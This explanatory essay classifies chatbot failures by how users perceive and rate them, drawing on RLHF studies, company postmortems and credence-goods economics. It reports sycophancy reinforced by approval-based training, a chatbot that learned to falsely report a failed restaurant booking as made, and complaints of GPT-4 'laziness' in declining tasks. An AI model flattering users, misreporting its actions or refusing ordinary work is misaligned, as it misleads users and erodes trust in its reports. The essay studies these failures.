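# Four kinds of AI failure by how users perceive and reward them

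## How a chatbot company learns what its users think

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are commercial products, and the companies that run them revise them several times a year, guided partly by users' reactions. People rate answers, complain, cancel subscriptions or come back the next day. The process by which these reactions lead to changes in the product is the commercial feedback loop. Some of a chatbot's failures annoy its users, while others please them, escape their notice, or hurt people who have never used it. How well a company can remove a failure by listening to its customers depends on which reactions it receives and what it does with them.

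### The signals

| Signal | Who gives it | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The person who wrote the prompt, if they choose to | Usually right after reading | One answer |
| Heart or other emoji | The person who wrote the prompt, if they choose to | Right after reading, often at the end of a chat | One answer |
| Side-by-side choice | A user to whom the product shows two answers | Before the chat goes on | Which of the two is better |
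| Asking for a new answer | The person who wrote the prompt | Right after reading | One answer, by implication |
| Complaint | Anyone who cares enough to write | Any time, sometimes weeks later | Anything, from one answer to the loss of a favourite model |
| Cancellation | A paying subscriber | Any time | The whole product, price included |
| Return visit | Every user, without meaning to | The next day or the next week | The whole product |

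A user rating is a reaction, such as a thumb or a heart, that the person who wrote the prompt gives inside the product. Most people never give one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message by holding a finger on it, and found about one heart per thousand messages. The hearts were concentrated in friendly conversation, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used one to end a conversation warmly. A company that counts hearts therefore has a small and rather unrepresentative sample of what its users think. Earlier chatbots had the same problem. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system for Amazon's Alexa that asked users to score each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Its developers trained on 4,340 scored dialogues, discarded the unscored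 ones, and acknowledged that this introduced a significant bias.

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the chatbot company can collect more than the rating. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Google also logs which model wrote the answer and with what settings, according to *Feedback*, the policy for its developer workbench AI Studio. An engineer can therefore look up what the user was reacting to, but not the reason for the reaction unless the user typed a comment.

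Side-by-side choices have a different gap because they show the company which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. ChatGPT sometimes gives users two answers and has them choose the one they prefer. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that both answers were often wrong and that they had to pick one anyway.

Companies can also infer approval from behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study on the Chai chat platform, counted an answer as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. It also used requests for a new answer as a label. Return visits take longer to observe but are closer to what a business wants, and Han and colleagues checked whether ratings predicted them. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher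 odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already like a product probably tap more hearts and come back more, so these correlations don't show that earning an extra heart brings anyone back.

Complaints are the messiest signal, and those about the same model can conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained that it was fawning (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*). OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself, then restored it for paying subscribers after receiving many complaints (Telecinco, *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico*, 2026).

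### Reading the signals and deciding

A company can use these signals in two ways. In the older way, people read them and decide whether to launch, fix or withdraw a version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record many such decisions. In May 2025 the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT "by popular demand". In January 2026 it cut the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends working before it answers, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. In March 2026 it released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer caveats and dead ends, a change it credited to user feedback.

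After the cut in thinking time, every user could feel the shorter wait, but very few could tell whether longer thinking would have caught a mistake. OpenAI describes its experiments as a search for the best balance of quality and speed, so it presumably measures quality by means other than user reactions. It does have sources besides its users. In June 2025 it pulled a version of o4-mini within a week because its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

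Companies usually collect users' reactions before a launch with an A/B test. They give a new version to randomly chosen users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare how the groups behave. Because users are assigned by chance, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Han and colleagues ran a three-way test with about a million prompts in each group. Users gave hearts to 0.1% of the existing version's messages, or roughly 1,000 in all. Two new versions received about 1,097 and 1,280. The larger gain is far beyond chance, while the smaller is barely statistically significant. Detecting a change in such a rare signal therefore takes a very large number of prompts, and even then the test measures only what the company has chosen to count.

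### Turning the signals into a reward

The other way is for the company to convert the signals into a number and train the chatbot to increase that number, without a person reading the signals.

The process starts with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million examples, each containing a conversation, the chatbot's latest answer, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare, they increased the share of examples with a heart to one in ten. They then trained a small language model to estimate the probability that an answer would earn a heart.

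Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When a user says thank you, for example, the chatbot might draft one reply that wishes them a wonderful rest of the day and another that wishes them a blessed day full of joy, love and positivity. Meta's reward model gave higher scores to gushing replies like the second. Training then makes the chatbot slightly more likely to write that way the next time somebody says thanks, without anyone instructing it to. Meta's researchers had the chatbot draft four candidates at a time, trained it on the best-scoring one, and repeated this for about 10,000 steps.

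In ordinary RLHF, the preferences come from annotators, whom the company trains to judge answers against written guidelines. A thumb or a heart is an author-coupled rating: the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage, since annotators may not share the priorities of real users. But it also makes the ratings more vulnerable to flattery, because a user who shares their own poem has far more reason than an annotator to be charmed by lavish praise of it.

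How far the chatbot moves depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes it towards high-scoring answers and away from its starting behaviour. In Meta's experiment, the controls on this pressure included the weight on the heart score and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The A/B test compared three versions, with heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. At a heart weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

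A reward model can learn only what is reflected in the ratings it is trained on. Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

Deciding which versions to release can work much like training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, points out that a company that keeps testing changes and ships only those with satisfactory retention figures is running a kind of evolution, even if nobody intends it. Han and colleagues come close to automating that selection. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rate in live tests. They propose blocking releases that would lower the score, though they say it should never be the only check.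 Training still selects among thousands of drafts rather than a handful of versions, so a small bias in the signal has many more chances to add up.

### How OpenAI updates ChatGPT

After OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it described both uses in one product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers start with a base model trained on a large body of text. They apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, and OpenAI concedes that choosing the right set of signals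 is difficult.

OpenAI tests the finished candidate offline on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as maths, coding and chat. Experienced staff also spend time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". At that time, safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

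User approval can therefore be used twice, first in the reward that trains a model and then in the test that evaluates it. If training has pushed the model too far towards what earns a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will tend to show an improvement. The people who do vibe checks between the two stages are better placed to object, but this only helps if someone acts on their objections.

OpenAI later began scoring answers for excessive agreeableness and using the score as a separate reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It also measured this behaviour in early A/B tests by examining a random sample of answers, and found 69% less of it among free users and 75% less among paying users than with GPT-4o. A/B tests can therefore measure something other than user approval, if the company knows what to look for. OpenAI has since published a broader test on its alignment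 blog of how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, in which GPT-4o scored 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

The largest addition dates from June 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer, has the candidate model write a new one, and searches the results for bad behaviour. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, its forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and OpenAI presents it as a complement to the existing checks. Unlike in an A/B test, users cannot react to the new answers. A failure they would have enjoyed can therefore show up as readily as one they would have hated, but only if the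 graders recognise it as a failure.

### When agreement is a fault

Sycophancy forced these changes. A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user in a situation that calls for correction or doubt. Agreement is often right, though. A chatbot should agree with someone who writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and it should praise a good essay.

Even a careful observer can find it hard to tell whether a chatbot is echoing the user or giving the correct answer. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then claimed the opposite in a fresh conversation. The chatbot agreed only in part with the first claim but answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. It may have been drifting towards whatever the user believed, or the evidence may favour the second claim and the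 firmer yes may have been correct, but one pair of replies isn't enough to tell.

OpenAI's rules try to separate style from substance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the Model Spec of 29 October 2026 treats users' comments and context as evidence of the style they prefer. Users may also ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because users seem likely to welcome it. Ratings do not make this distinction, because a thumbs-up for a friendly answer is recorded the same way whether the answer is right or wrong.

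OpenAI said in its May 2025 account that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It is much less safe to assume that a failure will produce a thumbs-down. The user may notice the failure and press thumbs-down, like it and press thumbs-up, or read on without noticing it, and the person it harms may not be a user. Failures therefore differ in whether they affect these signals and, if they do, whether the effect is negative or positive.

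## The four kinds defined and tested on hard cases

Three questions, asked in order, sort a chatbot's failures by who suffers from them and how that person's rating responds.

1. Does the harm fall mainly on someone other than the user? If it does, the fault is a third-party failure.
2. If the user bears most of the harm, can they see the behaviour that causes it when they rate the answer? If they can't, it is an unnoticed failure.
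3. If they can see it, does it lower their rating or raise it? A behaviour that lowers the rating is a noticed failure, and one that raises it is a rewarded failure.

Here, a user "sees" a behaviour if they notice what the chatbot did, whether or not they think it was wrong. "Lower" and "raise" compare the rating with what the same answer would have earned without the fault. If a user sees a small fault and doesn't care, the rating stays the same, and the company learns as little as if nobody had seen it. The division only organises evidence from several fields, and economists worked out most of its parts decades before anyone could rate a chatbot's answer.

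Suppose a woman who is starting a boiler-servicing business asks a chatbot to review her plan. The reply has four faults. The columns of its cost table run together, so she can't read them. It calls the plan exceptional and ready for investors, although by her own figures she runs out of cash in the fourth month. It overstates the turnover at which she must register for sales tax. It suggests that she phone a rival's customers and warn them that their newly serviced boilers may be unsafe, so that they pay her for an inspection they don't need.

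| Fault | Who bears most of the harm | Can she see it when she rates? | Effect on her rating | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken table | She does | Yes | Lowers it | Noticed failure |
| Undeserved praise | She does | Yes, she sees the praise | Raises it | Rewarded failure |
| Wrong tax threshold | She does | No | None | Unnoticed failure |
| Advice to alarm the rival's customers | The customers | She sees the advice | Could go either way | Third-party failure |

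She can give only one rating for all four faults. If the praise delights her and the table doesn't bother her much, she presses thumbs-up, and the company receives a vote for the whole reply, including the wrong threshold and the dishonest phone calls. The four kinds therefore describe individual faults, and a single reply can contain several of them.

### Costs that fall on other people

Noticed, rewarded and unnoticed failures differ in how the user perceives them, while third-party failures differ from all three in who is harmed. Mixing two principles would normally make the categories overlap. Judged by perception alone, the advice about the phone calls would be a rewarded failure if the founder liked the prospect of extra sales, a noticed failure if she found the advice shabby, and an unnoticed failure if she believed the boilers really might be dangerous. In every case, the rival's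 customers would pay for a needless inspection. Asking about the victim first therefore makes the advice a third-party failure, whatever she thinks of it.

This order also has a practical reason. When a failure harms the user, her ratings may change once she learns of the harm. But telling the founder how much money the rival's customers would waste changes her rating only if she cares more about those customers than about the sales. Some users do care and press thumbs-down, so ratings of third-party failures are mixed, and the company learns of these failures only from people who have something to gain by not reporting them.

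Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The customers with the boilers fit this definition well, since they took no part in the chat. But plenty of good advice also leaves an outsider worse off. If the chatbot had told the founder to charge less than her rival, the rival would have lost business, its customers would have saved money, and few people would have called the advice a failure. Also, smoke reaches the neighbours by itself, whereas the phone calls happen only if the founder decides to make them, so she shares the responsibility with the chatbot.

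### What a user can judge in time

*Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restated a distinction Nelson had drawn in 1970 between two kinds of product quality. Buyers can check search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They discover experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. A false claim about a dress gains the seller little, because the shopper will look at the dress before buying it. The shopper's main recourse against a false claim about tuna is to refuse to buy that brand again.

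*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) illustrates all three kinds with a restaurant meal. Diners can read the price before they order and taste the food once it comes, but they can't confirm that the ingredients were organic even after the meal.

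For a chatbot, the moment that matters is when the user rates the reply, rather than when she buys the product. The founder sees the broken table as soon as she opens the reply, just as a shopper sees the style of a dress before buying it. The wrong tax threshold is like the taste of tuna, which a shopper learns only after buying it, but the founder has to wait a year, until the tax office bills her. By then she has long since pressed thumbs-up, though she can still cancel her subscription. Now suppose the reply had also recommended a more expensive insurance policy than she needed. The policy would cover her well, and she might never learn that a cheaper one would have been enough. Both the tax threshold and the insurance are unnoticed failures when she rates the reply, but Nelson's remedy of not buying again can work only on the tax threshold.

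The insurance advice is close to the case that economists have studied most. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) explain that a car owner can tell that a repair cured the problem but not whether the whole repair was necessary. They attribute this difficulty to a gap in expertise and to the savings from having one supplier both diagnose the fault and fix it. A chatbot that finds the weak points in a business plan and then rewrites it also does both jobs. But mechanics in their model earn more by prescribing extra hours of work, while nobody at a chatbot company profits from a wrong tax threshold. An unnoticed failure can persist without any fraud because users don't give it a lower rating.

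Economists don't fully agree on what a credence good is. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces two strands of research back to Darby and Karni's paper. One covers goods where buyers don't know what they need, such as insurance, and the other covers goods where buyers know what they want but can't check that they got it, such as organic food. Chatbots can fail in both situations. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract knows what they want but can't easily tell whether the summary left out an important clause. Someone who asks which kind of contract to sign may not know what to look for.

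The theory also assumes that buyers know when they can't judge what they are buying, an assumption that Lantzy and colleagues noticed researchers had hardly tested. A founder who knows she can't judge tax advice might ask an accountant or leave the answer unrated, but one who doesn't know this will sincerely press thumbs-up. When Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews, they found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. A patient can back up a claim that the doctor was punctual by giving the number of minutes, but has little to support a claim that the doctor was knowledgeable. A thumbs-up on a tax answer is a claim of the second kind, and it contains no text that could reveal the lack of support.

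They also point out that most products mix search, experience and credence qualities, but most research on reviews treats each review as a single verdict. Chatbot ratings have the same problem, because one thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers the whole answer. A user can judge the answer's layout and tone at once but may never be able to judge its substance.

### Liking what does harm

The undeserved praise fits none of these categories. A shopper who enjoys the tuna has judged it correctly, because they bought it for its taste. But the founder's enjoyment of the praise is not evidence that it helped her.

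The praise and the tax threshold are different kinds of fault, even though she doesn't know that the praise is undeserved or the threshold wrong. After reading the reply, she could tell that it praised her plan, but not that it overstated the threshold. Her rating also depends on the praise but not on whether the threshold is correct. She would probably have been less pleased if the chatbot had warned her about the fourth month instead of calling the plan exceptional, but the correct threshold would have pleased her just as much as the wrong one.

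Dan Jurafsky, a professor of linguistics and computer science, said that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* quotes him and describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. People who talked to a flattering version became surer that they were right, less inclined to make amends, and more likely to say they would come back to it.

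Another result in the same article seems to conflict with his remark. Participants judged the flattering and the less flattering chatbots equally objective, which suggests that they didn't recognise the flattery. People may know that chatbots flatter in general but fail to spot it in a particular reply. The flattery was easy to miss because the chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The chatbot answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It is easy to see that this reply supports the user, harder to see that the support is one-sided, and harder still to see that it makes an apology less likely. The reply counts as a rewarded failure if the user sees the support and likes it, even if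 they miss the rest.

Jurafsky's remark suggests dividing rewarded failures by how users rate flattery after being told what it does to them. If they rate it lower than before, their earlier approval was a mistake. If they still approve, they may simply like flattery even knowing its effects.

The economic concept that best fits the mistake is the internality, described in *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993). An internality occurs when someone ignores or underweights a consequence of their own behaviour for themselves. It is an externality within one person, and the one harmed is usually that person's later self.

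In an early experiment, 17 people had ten minutes to earn money by pressing either of two keys, and each press earned two cents. After each press they had to wait before they could press again. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often someone had chosen key 1 in their last ten presses. The best strategy was to press key 2 every time, and nobody did so. All but one person pressed key 1 more often than key 2, even though always pressing key 1 earned only 67% as much as the best strategy. Flattery may work in a similar way, if each flattering reply feels better than a frank one but a long run of them leaves the user with worse plans and more quarrels. The experimenters built the delayed penalty into their game, but the delayed harm from flattery has to be shown separately.

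Herrnstein and colleagues write the weight that a person gives to later effects as μ, which is 1 for someone who takes them fully into account and 0 for someone who ignores them. Applied to a chatbot, the idea is simple. Let a flattering reply give the user *g* more pleasure now than a frank one would, and let it cost them *c* later. They will prefer the flattery if *g* > μ*c*, and it will leave them worse off if *c* > *g*. Both conditions hold when

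μ*c* < *g* < *c*.

If *g* is 2, *c* is 5 and μ is 0.2, the user weighs a pleasure of 2 against a felt harm of 1, prefers the flattery, and ends up 3 worse off. The range of *g* for which this happens shrinks as μ rises and disappears at μ = 1. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down that people give seconds after reading probably reflects a low μ, since they have felt the pleasure but none of the harm.

A low μ can have more than one cause, so these cases don't divide neatly into mistakes and informed tastes. Herrnstein and colleagues distinguish people who are unaware of a consequence from people who know about it and give in anyway. A workaholic may not realise that long hours are damaging life at home, or may realise it and find the work irresistible. Users who know what flattery does, regret it and still press thumbs-up aren't mistaken about the facts, but it would be odd to call their choice an informed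 taste. Telling them about the harm wouldn't change much. In the experiments, even explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly corrected people's tendency to choose the option that paid more at the moment.

Internality is also a broader concept than rewarded failure. It includes bad habits that no company has a part in, and consequences that people overlook without enjoying the behaviour that causes them.

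Some economists would object to calling the user's preference an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes. Their objection is a strong one against a company that decides its users are wrong to like praise, with no evidence but its own disapproval. Someone who asks for a kind word about a poem after a bad week, and knows exactly what they are getting, hasn't obviously been harmed, and without harm there is no failure to classify. The case for calling flattery a failure is much stronger when the flattery changes something that users themselves care about, such as whether they stay on good terms with their partner or whether their business survives its first spring.

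### Hard cases

**A false court citation.** A tenant in a dispute with her landlord asks a chatbot for helpful precedents. She presses thumbs-up and sends a letter citing one of them, and a month later the landlord's lawyer replies that the case doesn't exist. The citation isn't hard to judge in the way a mechanic's diagnosis is, since she could have looked it up in a few minutes. But few people check a citation before they rate an answer, and a sensible test has to go by what users see in ordinary use. The invented case is an unnoticed failure if judged by her thumbs-up, but a noticed one if judged by the angry complaint she sends a month later.

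A lawyer who looks up every citation before rating would have given the same answer a thumbs-down. Expertise has a similar effect in human services. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that the general population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. They also cite a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. When a chatbot company pools its ratings of legal answers, a few come from lawyers and many more from tenants, so the total will mostly reflect what the tenants could see.

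**A failed booking.** A chatbot tries to reserve a restaurant table, gets an error message, and reports that the table is booked. The user presses thumbs-up and learns the truth only on arriving at the restaurant. By the three questions, this is an unnoticed failure, because the user couldn't see the lie when they rated it. In the tax example, the correct threshold would have earned the same rating as the wrong one, but here an honest report that the booking had failed would probably have earned a worse rating than the lie. Training on ratings can therefore reinforce a failure that users don't notice. Researchers who trained a chatbot this way in a simulated booking service found that it learned to tell this lie.

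The false report is better kept separate from rewarded failures, because the user gave the thumbs-up for having a table and would withdraw it on learning that there was none. The company can also address false reports by asking for the rating on Sunday, which wouldn't work as well for flattery.

**A justified refusal.** The founder asks the chatbot to write a script for the calls to her rival's customers. It declines, and she presses thumbs-down. If the refusal was right, there is no failure, so the three questions don't apply. But she would give the same rating if the chatbot refused to write an ordinary reminder to her own customers, which would be a noticed failure. Her rating is therefore useful only after somebody has judged the refusal on its merits.

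People resent unwelcome verdicts from human experts too. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed them than to one that had failed them. This gives inspectors a reason to be lenient, even though the figure doesn't prove that drivers were punishing honesty, since some may have had a fair complaint about a careless test. Passing a car that should have failed is a third-party failure that the customer rewards, because the driver is happy and comes back while other people breathe the exhaust.

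**Flattery in a quarrel.** A user tells a chatbot about a row with their partner, and the chatbot takes the user's side. The user presses thumbs-up and doesn't apologise. The user may lose a relationship they value, and the partner doesn't get an apology they deserved, so the kind of failure depends on who suffers more. If the row was about the washing-up and the partner has forgotten it by morning, while the user gets steadily worse at admitting fault, this is a rewarded failure. In the case of the user who deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the girlfriend plausibly had more at stake, so it is a third-party failure.

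Often nobody can weigh the two harms, especially after hearing only one side of the story. It is then better to count two failures in one reply, one for each person harmed, because fixing one may do nothing to fix the other. If a user learns that flattery is wrecking their relationship, they might come to prefer franker advice, which would also benefit the partner. But they would have no such reason to change if they didn't much mind losing the partner.

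A failure's kind thus depends on the user, the moment and the feedback signal. "Invented citations are an unnoticed failure" roughly means "most users haven't spotted them by the time they give a thumbs up or down". A company can therefore sometimes change a failure's kind without changing the model. If it puts a working link beside every citation, more tenants will discover that the cited case doesn't exist before they rate the answer.

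## Failures users notice and dislike

The company is more likely to repair the broken cost table than the other three faults in the reply about the boiler business, because the founder can see it and dislikes it, and nobody benefits from it. But four things have to happen first. Users have to see the fault and blame the chatbot for it, rather than their browser or their own prompt. Enough of them have to report it or stop using the product that the company notices. Its engineers have to trace the reports to something they can change. Finally, the repair has to be worth the money and effort, and worth annoying any users who preferred the product as it was.

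### Reaching the company

Very few annoyed users press the dislike button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated a question 10,337 times, reworded one 4,773 times and typed a complaint 199 times. A repeated question doesn't always mean the first answer was bad. But if only one in ten repeats followed a bad answer, those repeats would still outnumber the dislikes by more than fifteen to one.

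Professional developers also rarely use rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 0.6% of its turns. The researchers then used a language model to judge the tone of the developers' next messages. It detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, and roughly seven in eight of those were negative. The average tone of a developer's messages over four weeks had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant in the next four, so departures were a poor guide to annoyance.

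Some users who dislike an AI's answer have no way to send feedback, or aren't sure what the feedback buttons are for. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 8 gave users no way to send feedback about those features. They then asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem and report it through a prototype form. The participants disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons referred to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Some who had a more serious problem to report, such as a potentially harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and looked for customer support or a "report" option in the menus. Thirteen people are too few to say how common this is, but a company that counts only thumbs could miss some of the most serious complaints.

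### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has traced two waves of complaints about Claude to six faults and published the dates. The first began in early August 2025, when some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, once the reports became more frequent and persistent.

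The second wave concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes the company made in March and April 2026. Anthropic started investigating in early March and again had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary complaints.

| Fault | Began | Repaired | Days | Why Anthropic's checks didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
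| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so evaluations didn't capture the decline |
| Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters only afterwards |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 17 | The bug came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on |
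| Claude Code thought less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Two unrelated changes hid the bug from staff |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | The first evaluations showed no loss, but a broader set included one with a 3% drop |

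The oldest of these faults shows why early complaints can look like noise. At first it sent only 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. A user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so a few people had repeated trouble while most saw nothing unusual. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, two days later. Complaints spiked on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

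Overlapping faults made both waves harder to trace. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. An engineer who pooled all the complaints would have seen a vague decline with no obvious cause.

Specific complaints helped most. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they relied partly on what users chose to send. In September 2025, after the company had removed the third bug from Claude Haiku 3.5, it learned from user reports of similar problems in Claude Opus 3. In 2026, it credited the repairs to people who had sent in, or posted online, examples that its engineers could reproduce.

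The last step, justifying the repair, was fairly easy here. For most of the faults, engineers only had to reverse a recent change or correct a mistake in the code. For the discarded words, they switched to a more exact calculation and accepted a minor loss of efficiency. But companies are more likely to publish an account like this after they have found the cause, so we can't tell from the dates how many complaints are never traced.

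As developers fix the obvious faults, the remaining complaints tend to be about subtler ones. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) tracked problems that users reported with open-source models. For the original version of Qwen, 146 of 245 reports (59.6%) were about crashes. For later versions, the reports shifted towards the quality of the models' output. These are shares of reports, so they don't prove that crashes became rarer for each user, but they are consistent with developers fixing the most visible faults first.

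### One user's fix, another user's fault

Anthropic made all three of its 2026 changes to spare users a wait or a long read. In February, it set Claude Code to think hard by default. Some users complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so the company lowered the setting on 4 March. Other users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the lower one. After hearing from more customers, the company reversed the change.

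Both groups described real effects of longer thinking, which generally gives better answers but takes more time. OpenAI had made the same trade with GPT-5.2 two months earlier. An adjustable setting lets each group have what it wants, but everyone who never changes it gets the default. The silence of people who stayed on the lower setting is also hard to interpret, since they may have liked the speed or not noticed the loss of quality.

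Complaints about length can lead to a similar mistake. Long-windedness was the most common fault in the bad answers that Hong and colleagues collected, so a company that listens to its users has good reason to shorten its chatbot's replies. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was also wordy, but the company says the extra words made it better at hard problems. When Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, it wrote worse code.

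Many requests for a change express personal taste. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They collected critical follow-up messages from real conversations and had a language model decide which ones would apply to everybody who asked the same question. The model selected 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample. Applying much of the remaining feedback to all users would make answers worse for some of them.

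### Worse answers or higher standards

Some complaints never get a clear explanation. In late 2023, users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, said that it had become lazy. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* on 1 December that entrepreneurs, executives and other professionals had found it refusing some tasks or telling them how to do the work themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, users had complained of declining quality for months, and recent complaints were often about incomplete code. The Independent reported that some users suspected OpenAI was giving shorter answers to save money.

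On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that any laziness was unintentional, and that it was looking into the problem. In a follow-up post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, it added that the problem might affect only some prompts and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice such patterns. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised that ChatGPT would be "much less lazy".

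One user asked how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed anything. The 11 November version may have been worse than the one before it, a possibility OpenAI's statement didn't rule out. Or the model may have stayed the same while its users became harder to please.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested the second possibility with data from the same period. They analysed about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from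 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The increase also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. They could still recognize the better answer but had become less willing to accept either. Chen and colleagues can't say whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws. People who compare chatbots for fun may also be pickier than most.

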